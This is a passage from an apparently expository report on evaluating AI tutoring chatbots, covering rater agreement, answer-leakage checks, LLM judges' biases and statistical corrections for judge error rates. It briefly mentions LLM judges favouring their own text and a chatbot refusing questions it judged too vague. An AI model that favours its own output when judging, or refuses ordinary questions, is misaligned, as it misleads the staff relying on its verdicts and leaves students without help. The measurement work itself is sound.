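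The models' kappa against the consensus can't be compared directly with the two researchers' kappa before discussion, though both were in the high 0.50s, because a consensus is easier to agree with than another individual. If the discussion always settled on one of the two original labels, each researcher would have matched the consensus on about 85 of the 100 excerpts on average, for a kappa of roughly 0.8. That figure favours the researchers, because they wrote the consensus, so we can't tell from the study whether a third person would have done better than the models.

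Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many excerpts from the categories hardest to tell apart, so agreement on ordinary transcripts could be higher. The transcripts also left out the shared screen and the student's tone of voice, which may explain some of the disagreement among people.

Most importantly, the study tests whether models can diagnose a student's difficulty, not whether they can tell what the student wanted. A student who has made a procedural slip might want a hint, a correction or just confirmation that something is wrong. If models show the same tendency when judging intent, they will tend to infer that a student wants a concept explained when the message doesn't show it. Nobody has tested this, but a course could easily compare how often its judge and its instructors choose "unclear". Models can agree on a wrong reading, but disagreement among them may still be a useful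 sign that a message is ambiguous.

### Does the reply give that kind of help?

Once the request is known, the evaluator can compare it with the reply. Jin and colleagues did this with two measures for 209 questions in which students had made a specific request. Coverage is the share of replies that include the form of help the student asked for, and precision is the share that include only that form. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, had a coverage of 73% but a precision of 31%. A student who asked for a hint might also get an explanation and the finished code.

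When the researchers told the chatbot which form of help the student had requested, coverage rose to 86% and precision to 61%. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the replies, with an F1 of 0.768 for the form of help. The two measures are still more informative than a single alignment score, because a reply that gives too much help needs different changes from one that omits the help requested.

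Another option is to measure how much of the work a reply does for the student. Lee, Park and colleagues use five levels: no substantial help, prompting the student to think, hinting, explaining an approach, and solving the task completely. Two people agreed on the level for 95% of 300 replies (kappa 0.901), so the scale is clear enough for human raters. An automated classifier using GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, matched the agreed human label on 75.3% of the 150 replies held back for testing.

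Most of the classifier's errors were between the top two levels, explanations and full solutions. Across the 300 replies, it labelled 57 full solutions as explanations and made the opposite mistake only 9 times. If a student asked for a hint, this confusion hardly matters, because both an explanation and a solution give too much away. If the student asked for an explanation, the classifier would often miss that the reply had solved the whole task. The study provides little evidence of how well it recognises hints, which were very rare. The classifier found only 43 among 14,637 replies from a general-purpose chatbot with no teaching instructions.

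#### Did the reply reveal the answer?

The narrowest of these checks is whether the tutor gave away the answer. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts a reply as revealing if it states any part of the final answer, or a key intermediate result the student was supposed to find. An equivalent form counts too, so a tutor who writes "20 + 4" has revealed the answer to 2 × 12. Confirming something the student has already worked out, asking a question, or hinting at what direction to take doesn't count.

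*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) automates a similar check in two stages. A simple program searches for the digits of the final answer, and an LLM judge examines any reply that contains them. For tutors' replies, the judge's average kappa with two human annotators was 0.81 on 30 examples. The researchers had refined the prompt until agreement was high, so agreement may be lower on new replies. The digit search would also miss many answers in a calculus course, such as "the series diverges" or "it has no limit", because they contain no digits.

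People don't always agree on whether a reply reveals the answer either. Three raters in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) each judged the same 240 candidate replies, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.240 to 0.628. A course therefore needs to define what counts as revealing the answer, especially for intermediate results, before it tests an automated check.

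Even a perfect check for revealed answers can't determine whether revealing one was a mistake. One student on the EPFL forum had read the solution to an exercise and asked where a factor of 1/2 came from. A good reply has to derive the 1/2, but a program that looked for intermediate results would flag that reply even though it gives the help the student requested. A similar problem arises when a student gets 3 for a limit and asks whether that's right. Confirming a correct answer reveals nothing new, but if the limit is 2, the tutor has to decide whether to give the right value or only say that 3 is wrong.

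### Should the tutor have helped that much?

Students may also ask for something other than what would help them most. Teachers often answer a request for help with a question, and they may ask a student who has the right answer to explain it. TutorMoments-Preview, a test from the research institute Ai2, measures whether a model chooses well between supporting a student and pushing them to think harder.

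Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, recruited 27 experienced mathematics teachers to read transcripts of human tutors working with US students in grades 2 to 7. The teachers marked moments when the tutor had supported or pushed the student, or should have. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for a push. The majority view became the correct answer in a test of 520 moments, half of which called for support and half for a push.

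At each moment, a language model takes over from the human tutor and writes three turns, while another model plays the student. The scoring then works as follows:

1. A scoring model receives the teachers' view of what the moment called for and describes what the tutor did.
2. It splits the description into short statements, such as "the tutor asks the student to explain the answer".
3. From these statements, it decides whether the tutor supported the student, pushed the student, or gave too much support.
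4. At a moment that called for support, the tutor succeeds by giving support but not too much. At one that called for a push, it succeeds by pushing without giving too much support.

The teachers have therefore already decided what the student needs, which is the hardest part. The scoring model only has to recognise what the tutor did.

To check this, the researchers ran the scoring on the human tutors' original turns in transcripts they hadn't used for development, and compared the results with the teachers' written descriptions. These figures are for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored the final test.

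| What the model looked for | Cases described by teachers that it found | Its detections that matched the teachers' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 90% | 96% |
| A push | 55% | 76% |
| Too much support, according to at least one teacher | 68% | 72% |
| Too much support, according to at least two teachers | 82% | 36% |

The scoring is good at recognising support but misses nearly half of the pushes. It finds most cases of excessive support that more than one teacher noticed, but it also flags many others. Some of these disagreements may not be errors, because the teachers wrote about what they found notable and didn't list everything the tutor did. The check used human tutors' turns, and models may push students in ways that are easier or harder to detect.

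#### What the scores mean

Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt was only an instruction to use knowledge of great tutoring, while the detailed prompt explained when to support students and when to push them. The table shows results for two of the models and the original human tutors.

| Tutor | Appropriate support | Appropriate push | Avoided too much support |
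|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 27% | 5% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 77% | 53% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 62% | 21% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, detailed prompt | 86% | 83% | 90% |

These numbers don't show that the models are better tutors than people. The human tutors were trained volunteers and college students, and the teachers had deliberately looked for moments that could have gone better. Anyone who replaces the tutor at those moments is likely to look good by comparison. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) therefore calls the human tutors "a naturalistic reference, not a ceiling". The detailed prompt also gave the models a description of the behaviour the test rewards, while the human tutors had no such instructions.

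The scores may overstate how well models adapt to the student, because a tutor can support and push in the same three turns without losing credit. Zhang, Ross and colleagues therefore measured how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment, with 0 meaning no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.18 with either prompt, close to the human tutors' score, even though the detailed prompt raised its rate of appropriate pushes from 21% to 83%. That prompt seems to have made it push more often in both kinds of moment instead of helping it judge when to push. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* adds that these early figures came from only about 50 moments of each kind and that the method of calculation pulled them towards zero. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the scoring and may have favoured its own style of tutoring.

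An evaluator can also judge whether help was needed by estimating what would have happened without it. In *DICE*, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) simulated mathematics tutoring sessions and compared each possible tutor action with not intervening. Many interventions made little or no difference. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acting as teachers stepped in early on brain teasers, even when the simulated student would have reached the right answer alone, while human teachers waited longer.

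A forum chatbot has to reply when a student asks a question, but a course could use simulated students to compare a hint with a full explanation. The result would depend on how realistically those students struggled. In the pilot runs for TutorMoments, the simulated students learned unrealistically easily, even though the model playing them had the real student's transcript to follow. A test with students like these would probably make a hint look sufficient more often than it is.

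## How well do automated ratings of teaching quality match those of teachers?

A reply can be correct, relevant and complete, and give the kind of help the student asked for, without teaching well. Suppose a student differentiates sin(x²), gets cos(x²) and asks for a hint. The reply "Not quite, have another look!" leaves the student to search for the mistake. A reply such as "You differentiated the sine correctly, but x² depends on x too. What is its derivative?" shows where the mistake is and what to do next. Pedagogical quality covers differences like this, along with tone and which of two replies a teacher would prefer overall.

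### Rating replies to students' mistakes

More than 50 teams tried to automate such ratings in a competition that Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*. Four of its tracks each asked one question about a tutor's reply:

- Mistake identification: does the reply recognise that the student has made a mistake?
- Mistake location: does it point to the mistake and explain what it is?
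- Providing guidance: does it offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint or an explanation, without revealing the answer straight away?
- Actionability: does it make clear what the student should do next?

The possible labels were "Yes", "To some extent" and "No". The replies were to school mathematics dialogues that end with a student's mistake. Seven language models and an expert tutor replied to each dialogue, and a novice tutor replied to some. Teams developed their systems on 2,476 labelled replies, then predicted the labels of 1,547 new ones.

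Most labels were "Yes", so a program that always answers "Yes" can look accurate. The main measure was therefore macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Track | Accuracy, always "Yes" | Best accuracy | Macro F1, always "Yes" | Best macro F1 | Best macro F1 with "Yes" and "To some extent" merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
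| Mistake identification | 73.6% | 88.0% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistake location | 58.1% | 76.8% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Providing guidance | 53.1% | 70.5% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Actionability | 49.2% | 75.6% | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Compared with always giving the same answer, the best systems made 54% fewer errors on mistake identification, 52% fewer on actionability, 45% fewer on mistake location and 37% fewer on guidance, the hardest of the four to rate. Accuracy alone makes evaluators seem much better at mistake identification than at actionability, because it doesn't account for how much more often the constant answer is right on identification.

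Much of the loss in score came from the middle label, "To some extent". It applied to only about 9% of the test replies on mistake identification but determined a third of the macro F1. Merging it with "Yes" raised the best score from 0.72 to 0.92. Automated evaluators can therefore usually tell when a reply ignores the mistake, but not when it deals with the mistake badly. Course staff who only want to catch complete failures could use the merged labels, but vague hints would then count as good ones.

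All of these scores somewhat overstate how well the systems perform. Each is the best of 86 to 153 submissions on the same test replies, and the best accuracy and the best F1 on a track sometimes come from different systems.

### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

*AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to compare a trained classifier with two LLM judges. The classifier is a small language model with 2 billion parameters, trained on all four questions at once. The researchers repeated examples with rare labels so that it would not learn to answer "Yes" every time. The judges were GPT-5 and Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluating text. The table compares their accuracy with that of the constant answer from the competition.

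| Question | Always "Yes" | Trained classifier | GPT-5 | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 74% | 86% | 67% | 58% |
| Mistake location | 58% | 67% | 68% | 53% |
| Providing guidance | 53% | 63% | 70% | 31% |
| Actionability | 49% | 70% | 58% | 46% |

Prometheus 2 was less accurate on every question than a baseline that always gives the same answer. GPT-5 was also less accurate than this baseline on mistake identification, but its ratings on that question were more informative because it recognised some of the rarer labels, reaching a macro F1 of 0.53.

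On guidance, GPT-5's macro F1 of 0.61 was higher than any competition team's, even though many teams had trained their systems on the labels. Judging guidance requires working out whether the help suits the particular mistake, and a large general model may do this better than a small one trained on 2,500 examples. The classifier's advantage on mistake identification and actionability may come from learning the annotators' standards, such as how explicit a reply must be to count as identifying a mistake.

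The classifier's ratings tend to be too favourable. Based on the counts that Naeem and colleagues published, it correctly identified about 86% of the "Yes" labels but only 59% of the "No" labels. In the other 41% of "No" cases, it rated the quality as at least partly present when the annotators had found it missing, which in a course would be a false pass.

Of the 14 people who tried the software, 11 had teaching experience. Most of the 14 thought the classifier was more accurate than GPT-5, and most agreed with the classifier's ratings more than half of the time. That is a low standard, and people saw the ratings before saying whether they agreed, which is an easier test than having them rate the replies independently.

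### Kindness is easier to rate than usefulness

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of eight experienced mathematics tutors. The four undergraduates and four PhD students had tutored for almost three years on average. They rated 40 replies to schoolchildren's mistakes on usefulness, caring and sounding human, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A useful reply had to help the student find and correct the mistake instead of giving the answer.

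Six tutors rated each reply. The reliability column shows how dependable their average rating was in each of the two sets of 20 replies, where 1 means the tutors' disagreements had no effect on the average.

| Quality | Rank correlation, GPT-4o and the tutors' average | Pearson's r | Reliability of the tutors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.541 | 0.618 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Caring | 0.787 | 0.866 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
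| Sounding human | 0.533 | 0.598 | 0.64 and 0.58 |

Disagreement among the tutors may explain part of the low correlation for sounding human. It can't explain why the correlation was lower for usefulness than for caring, because the tutors' averages were about equally reliable for both. With only 40 replies, though, the true rank correlation for usefulness could be from about 0.3 to 0.7.

A single tutor might not match the six tutors' average scores any better than GPT-4o did. Judging by the reliability figures, a seventh tutor's scores would correlate with that average at roughly 0.60 for usefulness, 0.56 for caring and 0.36 for sounding human. (The true values may be higher, because differences in strictness lower these reliability figures but don't affect correlations.) By this estimate, GPT-4o was about as good as another tutor at rating usefulness and much better at rating caring. However,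 its scores were already averages of ten runs, so more runs would hardly bring them closer to the tutors' scores.

*Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, 2025), a pilot study, found a similar contrast between tone and substance. Twelve people and an LLM judge answered yes-or-no questions about Socratic dialogues, in which a tutor teaches by asking questions. The tutor was helping a student draw a concept map, a diagram of ideas and their links. GPT-4o had written the dialogues, with some deliberate failures by the tutor.

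| What the question asked | Typical kappa between the judge and a person |
|---|---|
| Is the tone encouraging? | 0.97 |
| Is it clear what the student should do next? | 0.83 |
| Does the tutor help without giving the answer? | 0.62 |
| Does the conversation flow naturally? | 0.39 |
| Does the tutor show that they noticed the mistake? | 0.28 |
| Does the tutor correctly recognise a mistake? | 0.20 |

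These numbers are much less precise than they look. The design had two tutoring styles and three stages, so each person seems to have judged only six dialogues. If three of the six verdicts are "yes", a single disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.67. Only two of the twelve people worked in education, and five were unfamiliar with the Socratic method. The paper doesn't report how well the people agreed with one another, so the questions about mistakes may have been hard for everyone.

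### Do surface features explain the pattern?

Automated judges may do best on qualities that show in a reply's wording. A phrase such as "Great job" shows an encouraging tone, but a reply's usefulness depends on how it addresses the student's mistake.

The easiest cases in the BEA competition fit this explanation. Every team recognised that replies with phrases such as "It seems like there's a small mistake in your solution" identified a mistake, and that "That was a very good try!" gave the student nothing to do next.

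This also explains why recognising mistakes was the easiest track in the competition but the weakest result in the Socratic pilot. Every student in the competition had made a mistake, so an evaluator could do well by checking whether the tutor mentioned one. In the pilot, the judge first had to decide whether there was a mistake, and could answer "not applicable" if there was none. The hard part is understanding the student, as in the work on diagnosing students' errors.

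Similarly, the judge did well on guidance in the pilot, where guidance meant that the next step was clear. The competition called this actionability. Its guidance track also required the help to be correct and relevant, and the teams did worst on that track.

Cho and colleagues' main experiment shows how wording can raise a score. They gave people with no experience of tutoring mathematics different written guides to answering students' mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the most successful guide after reading real tutoring conversations, and included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60% of the replies written with this guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% for a guide GPT-4o wrote without the conversations. The most successful guide clearly improved the caring scores compared with a guide based on interviews with expert tutors, but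 made no measurable difference to the usefulness scores.

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* added up the human labels on the four BEA questions for replies to student mistakes and looked for features associated with a high total. Replies scored higher when they pressed the student to check an answer or explain their reasoning, or when they restated what the student had said. Politer replies scored slightly lower, mainly because they were less clear about the next step. These measurements are rough because automated classifiers detected most of the features, and the classifier for pressing students about accuracy was only modestly better than chance at ranking the clearest examples.

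Simple text measurements can't replace the ratings either. Shin and colleagues compared experts' ratings of a programming chatbot with dozens of such measurements, including length, vocabulary and similarity to the student's question. The correlations were mostly 0.30 or weaker. Higher-rated replies tended to be shorter and closer in meaning to the question, but hardly any measurement was related to whether the guidance was accurate.

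Surface features may therefore explain why judges are better at rating some qualities than others, but none of these studies tests this directly. A course could test it by adding "Great job so far!" to some replies and checking whether the judge's usefulness scores rise.

### Ratings that take the question into account

A low rating can reflect a poor question as well as a poor reply. If a student writes only "I don't understand part 2", no tutor can locate the mistake. Comparing two chatbots by their average ratings would be unfair if one received vaguer questions.

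Shin and colleagues allow for this by adding a term, γv, to their model of quality, difficulty and strictness:

log-odds of meeting the criterion = quality − difficulty − strictness + γv

Here v is 1 if the student gave enough information for a meaningful answer and 0 otherwise. Each criterion has its own γ, which measures how much that information helps. For example, seeing the student's work may help a lot with finding a mistake but not at all with keeping an encouraging tone.

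In a study of a programming chatbot, having enough information in the question raised the chance that an answer met a criterion by an estimated 4 to 8 percentage points. These estimates were all compatible with no effect, because only about 5% of the questions lacked information. The chatbot had also refused to answer questions it classified as lacking information, which removed many of the most informative cases. Adding the question's topic did not improve the model's predictions.

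The model's difficulty estimates are harder to accept. For a typical reply to a question with too little information, the model estimates a 19% chance of identifying the mistake and a 50% chance of providing guidance. Shin and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the chatbot's main weakness. But the experts approved about 52% of replies for identifying the mistake and only 40% for guidance. When both raters score every reply on every criterion, a model of this type should normally rank the criterion with the fewest approvals as the hardest. The published ranking is the reverse, and the small adjustment for missing information can't explain that.

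The approach is still useful when instructors score different replies or when students' questions vary a lot. A course that uses it should compare the model's results with the raw approval rates before drawing conclusions.

### Choosing between two replies

A judge can pick the better of two replies without using a scale, but the choice depends on how the judge weighs different qualities. Cho and colleagues' overall score was the plain average of usefulness, caring and sounding human. By that score, replies based on general tutoring tips were about as good as replies based on the guide drawn from real mathematics tutoring, because they were less useful but scored higher for tone. An instructor might well have preferred the more useful replies based on the guide.

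People may find automated comparisons of two replies more convincing than automated ratings of single replies. Participants in Naeem and colleagues' study agreed with Prometheus 2's ratings of single replies less than half of the time, but with its comparisons more than half of the time. A judge that scores both replies too high can still rank them correctly. On the EPFL forum, though, the judge and the raters differed most when comparing the chatbot's reply with the instructor's.

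Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because it comes first or second. The usual check is to judge every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge prefers the chatbot's reply to the instructor's in 70 of 100 pairs when the chatbot's comes first, and in 50 when it comes second. The verdict then changes with the order in at least 20 pairs. Averaging the two orders gives the chatbot a 60% win rate, but for individual pairs it is safer to count a changed verdict as a tie.

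In Cho and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote many of the replies and also scored them, so self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text, could have affected the results. With the best guide, GPT-4o's replies scored about 0.7 points higher than those of expert tutors on the 10-point scale. The main results held when the researchers had another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, score the replies again. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but both models may give higher scores to the same style. Comparing GPT-4o's scores with the tutors' ratings of the 40 replies could help to settle this by showing whether it overrated its own replies more than the human ones.

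Removing the authors' names doesn't make a comparison blind, because a model may still recognise their styles. In the fifth track of the BEA competition, the best system correctly identified which of nine tutors had written a reply 97% of the time, although it could rule out repeats because each tutor had written only one reply per dialogue. A model that recognises a style doesn't necessarily prefer it. Pauzi and colleagues took the simplest precaution and used different models for writing and judging.

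Automated evaluators may also rate one tutor's replies less accurately than another's. Across the competition, the teams' predictions differed from the human labels for 37% of the expert tutor's replies and 20% of GPT-4's. An evaluator with the same weakness would be poorly suited to judging whether a chatbot teaches as well as an instructor.

### Are the teachers right?

An evaluator that disagrees with a teacher may still be right. Annotators and the organisers, who are university researchers, produced the labels in the BEA competition. When all six organisers rated the same 83 replies, their agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They then discussed their differences and rated most of the remaining replies. This gave the teams clear labels to predict, but a different group might have settled those disagreements differently.

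Some labels are debatable, including those in the dialogue on which the teams did worst. In the dialogue's maths problem, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student works out that each person gets 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but rejects this because the three numbers differ. GPT-4 replied that these numbers were correct and explained how the student had misread the question. The annotators gave this reply a "No" on all four questions. Kochmar and colleagues attribute the teams' difficulty to the problem's ambiguity. Many teachers would probably have rated GPT-4's reply higher, but an evaluator that did so would have scored lower.

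Individual tutors' ratings are less reliable than the averages in Cho and colleagues' study. For usefulness, the average of six people's ratings had a reliability of 0.82, but the reliability of one tutor's ratings would be only about 0.43. A course that tests its automated judge against a single instructor may therefore find low agreement even if the judge is good.

This means that agreement with teachers can't be the final test of a rating. It doesn't make the judge's ratings more trustworthy than the teachers'. Teachers can explain their ratings, discuss them and see how students react to a reply.

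### Do the ratings predict what students learn?

A better test is whether students learn more from highly rated replies. The BEA ratings don't measure this, as *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* acknowledges. The ratings in Cho and colleagues' study don't either, because no student answered the new replies.

Recent trials suggest that a reply can have good qualities without helping students learn. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) reports that AI tuition was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one teaching. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the design. Students aged 16 to 18 at one college in England worked on difficult problems for two 20-minute rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to Khan Academy's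 AI tutor, a teacher or a search engine without AI, and analysed the answers of 149 students. Both the AI tutor and the teachers gave hints instead of answers. A rubric that covered only accuracy and withholding the answer could therefore have rated them about equally, although students did better with the teachers. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that the AI tool had trouble giving high-quality feedback, so a rubric that included feedback quality might have detected the difference.

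A question that a teacher might give full marks still doesn't help a student who ignores it. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports on a large study of Khan Academy's AI tutor. Access to the tutor did not improve mathematics results beyond what students gained from Khan Academy's practice exercises alone.

Results also vary between tutors and students. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes two studies by one researcher. A little practice with an AI tutor seemed to help struggling middle-school students in the first, while an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades in the second. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Stanford SCALE counts 52 studies that can support causal conclusions about AI in education, up from 20 in March, but warns against applying their findings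 to American schools in general.

These trials test whether a tutor works but don't show whether ratings can identify which replies help students learn. To test that, course staff would have to write two acceptable replies to the same question, have instructors and the judge rate both, and show each student one of them at random. Without random assignment, the comparison could be misleading, because stronger students may ask clearer questions and get better replies. If students who saw the higher-rated reply were more likely to solve a similar problem without help, the ratings would be measuring something that matters for learning.

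## How can a course evaluate thousands of answers?

### What it costs to read everything

To choose a model for the calculus chatbot, the EPFL course instructor rated each candidate's answers to 40 student questions for correctness, relevance and completeness. Barghorn and colleagues report that this took about 3.5 hours per model, or a little over five minutes per answer. At that rate, rating answers to the 569 questions students had asked on the live forum by late November would take about 50 hours. Rating 10,000 answers would take 875 hours, or nearly 22 weeks of full-time work.

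Fifty hours is manageable over a semester, but questions don't arrive evenly. The forum received almost nine questions a day on average, and rating the answers would take about 45 minutes. On the busiest day it received 27, which would take nearly two and a half hours. The rush of nearly 700 questions before the exam would have taken about three hours a day for three weeks. These figures cover only rating, and writing a better answer takes longer.

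An automated judge costs far less. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.4 could grade 976 short exam answers once for $0.58, excluding the cost of any text the model writes while reasoning. Tutoring replies are longer and reasoning adds to the cost, but even at a hundred times this price per answer, grading 10,000 answers would cost about $600.

A course can use an automated judge's verdicts to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong or to choose which answers an instructor should read. A judge can be good enough for one purpose but not the other.

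### Estimating how often the chatbot is wrong

Suppose a judge flags 1,600 of 10,000 answers as wrong. The true number is probably different, because the judge misses some wrong answers and flags some correct ones. If instructors have found that it catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 90% of correct ones, the course can use those rates to correct the count.

Let e be the true share of wrong answers. The judge should flag 0.7e of all answers correctly and 0.1(1 − e) by mistake. Together these make up the 16% that it flagged, so 0.7e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.16, and e is 0.10. In general,

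e = (f − a) / (c − a)

where f is the share of answers flagged, c is the share of wrong answers the judge catches, and a is the share of right answers it flags by mistake.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 8,400 | 10,000 |

Only 44% of the flags are right, and 300 wrong answers pass. The corrected total is still exactly 1,000, because the correction can recover the number of wrong answers without identifying which ones they are.

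The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and simulates a judge with the same error rates as in this example. At those rates, misses and false alarms cancel out only when 25% of answers are wrong. If fewer are wrong, the judge flags too many answers, and if more are wrong, it flags too few.

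Uncorrected figures therefore also understate the difference between two chatbots. If one chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and another 30%, this judge will flag 16% and 28% of their answers, so a gap of 20 percentage points looks like a gap of 12.

#### How many answers do instructors need to label?

The judge's error rates have to come from answers that instructors have also rated. Suppose instructors label 200 randomly chosen answers, which takes 17.5 hours. Only about 20 of these will be wrong. If the judge catches 14 of the 20, its true catch rate could be from about 48% to 85%, so about 150 to 520 wrong answers could pass.

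This uncertainty carries over to the corrected error rate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. The instructors' 200 labels alone give a margin of only about 4.2 points, so with this judge, using the 10,000 automated verdicts makes the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. The corrected estimate would have been no more precise with any of the seven than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

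Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Instead of estimating the judge's two error rates, it starts from the instructors' labels and adjusts for how typical the sample looks to the judge:

e = W + λ(F − S)

W is the share of the labelled sample that instructors found wrong, S is the share of the sample that the judge flagged, and F is the share of all answers that it flagged. In the basic version, λ is 1. A refined version uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which gives a poor judge less influence.

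Suppose instructors find that 10.5% of the 200 sampled answers are wrong. The judge flags 17% of the sample but only 16% of all 10,000 answers, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of wrong answers than the full set. The basic version subtracts the whole percentage point and estimates an error rate of 9.5%. With this judge, the best λ is about 0.39, so the adjusted version subtracts only 0.39 points and estimates 10.1%.

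*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the error-rate correction when the samples are large. Its formulas give the following margins for the example judge.

| Method (200 labels, 10,000 judged answers) | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ±7.5 |
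| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.8 |
| Instructors' labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±3.6 |

The judge helps here only with the best λ, and even then only modestly. The 200 labels become worth about 260, which saves the instructors roughly five hours. A judge that correctly identified 90% of wrong answers and 98% of right ones would make the same 200 labels worth nearly 700. Improving the judge would therefore help more than having it rate more answers. *The RAT* (2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of answers based on retrieved documents, similarly concludes that large numbers of unreliable automated labels can't replace even a modest number of human ones.

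#### When the labels go out of date

A course that labels answers once, in September, may be able to use the results all year, depending on what changes in the meantime.

The error-rate correction still works if the share of wrong answers is the only thing that has changed. Suppose a difficult topic doubles the chatbot's error rate from 10% to 20%. The judge now flags 22% of answers, and the correction gives (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.60, which is the true 20%. Prediction-powered inference with the September labels gives too low a figure. The judge flagged 6 percentage points too many answers in September, so the basic version subtracts 6 from 22 and reports 16%. The error-rate correction is therefore useful for following a forum from week to week, despite its wide margin of error.

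The correction for the judge's errors fails if the judge's error rates change, as they may when course staff replace the chatbot. Suppose the new chatbot is also wrong 10% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge catches only half of them. The judge then flags 14% of answers, and a correction based on the old error rates gives an estimated error rate of 6.7%. Staff would wrongly conclude that the new chatbot makes a third fewer errors.

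*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that real judges can vary this much. It scores a judge by adding the share of wrong answers it marks wrong to the share of right answers it marks right, then subtracting 1. A perfect judge scores 1, guessing scores 0, and the example judge scores 0.6. On biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. The correction divides by the judge's score, so a score of 0.09 multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by about eleven.

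The same chatbot can be easier or harder to judge depending on the model it runs on. When Farinas and colleagues ran their policy chatbot on an uncompressed model, the judge agreed with people on correctness much more often.

The judge may also change without the course doing anything. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools used by millions of schoolteachers, had an automated evaluator for factual accuracy. Its pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) traces the drop to an upgrade by the judge model's supplier. The answers hadn't become worse, but the team had to spend time establishing that. A course should keep a fixed set of labelled answers and run the judge on it after every update. Each run takes minutes and needs no new labels.

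New lecture notes, exercises or conventions can have a similar effect. Raikote and colleagues calibrated their grader's confidence on earlier years of a data mining course and found it overconfident on the 2025 exam. A course therefore needs new labels when it changes the chatbot, the judge, the judge's prompt or the material. Labelling a few random answers every week would also help detect unannounced changes.

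### Choosing which answers to read

Although most of the example judge's flags are wrong, they are useful for choosing which answers to read. Reading all 1,600 flagged answers would take 140 hours and uncover 700 errors, or 12 minutes per error. Reading answers at random would take over 50 minutes per error.

These figures depend heavily on how common errors are, because when the chatbot makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the judge's flags are correct. If only 1% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, the same judge would flag 70 wrong answers and 990 right ones, and an instructor would spend about 80 minutes on each error found.

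#### Confidence

Some automated graders output a confidence score with each mark, so a course can send only the doubtful cases to an instructor. Raikote and colleagues' grader, a small open model, calculates a probability for each possible mark and uses the highest probability as its confidence score. Such probabilities are often too high, so the researchers rescale them to match how often the grader is right. An instructor then grades every answer with a score below a threshold.

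The researchers tested this on 180 exam answers. In 12 cases, the grader's mark differed from the teacher's by at least two points.

| Confidence threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 of 12 |
| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 9 of 12 |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 of 12 |

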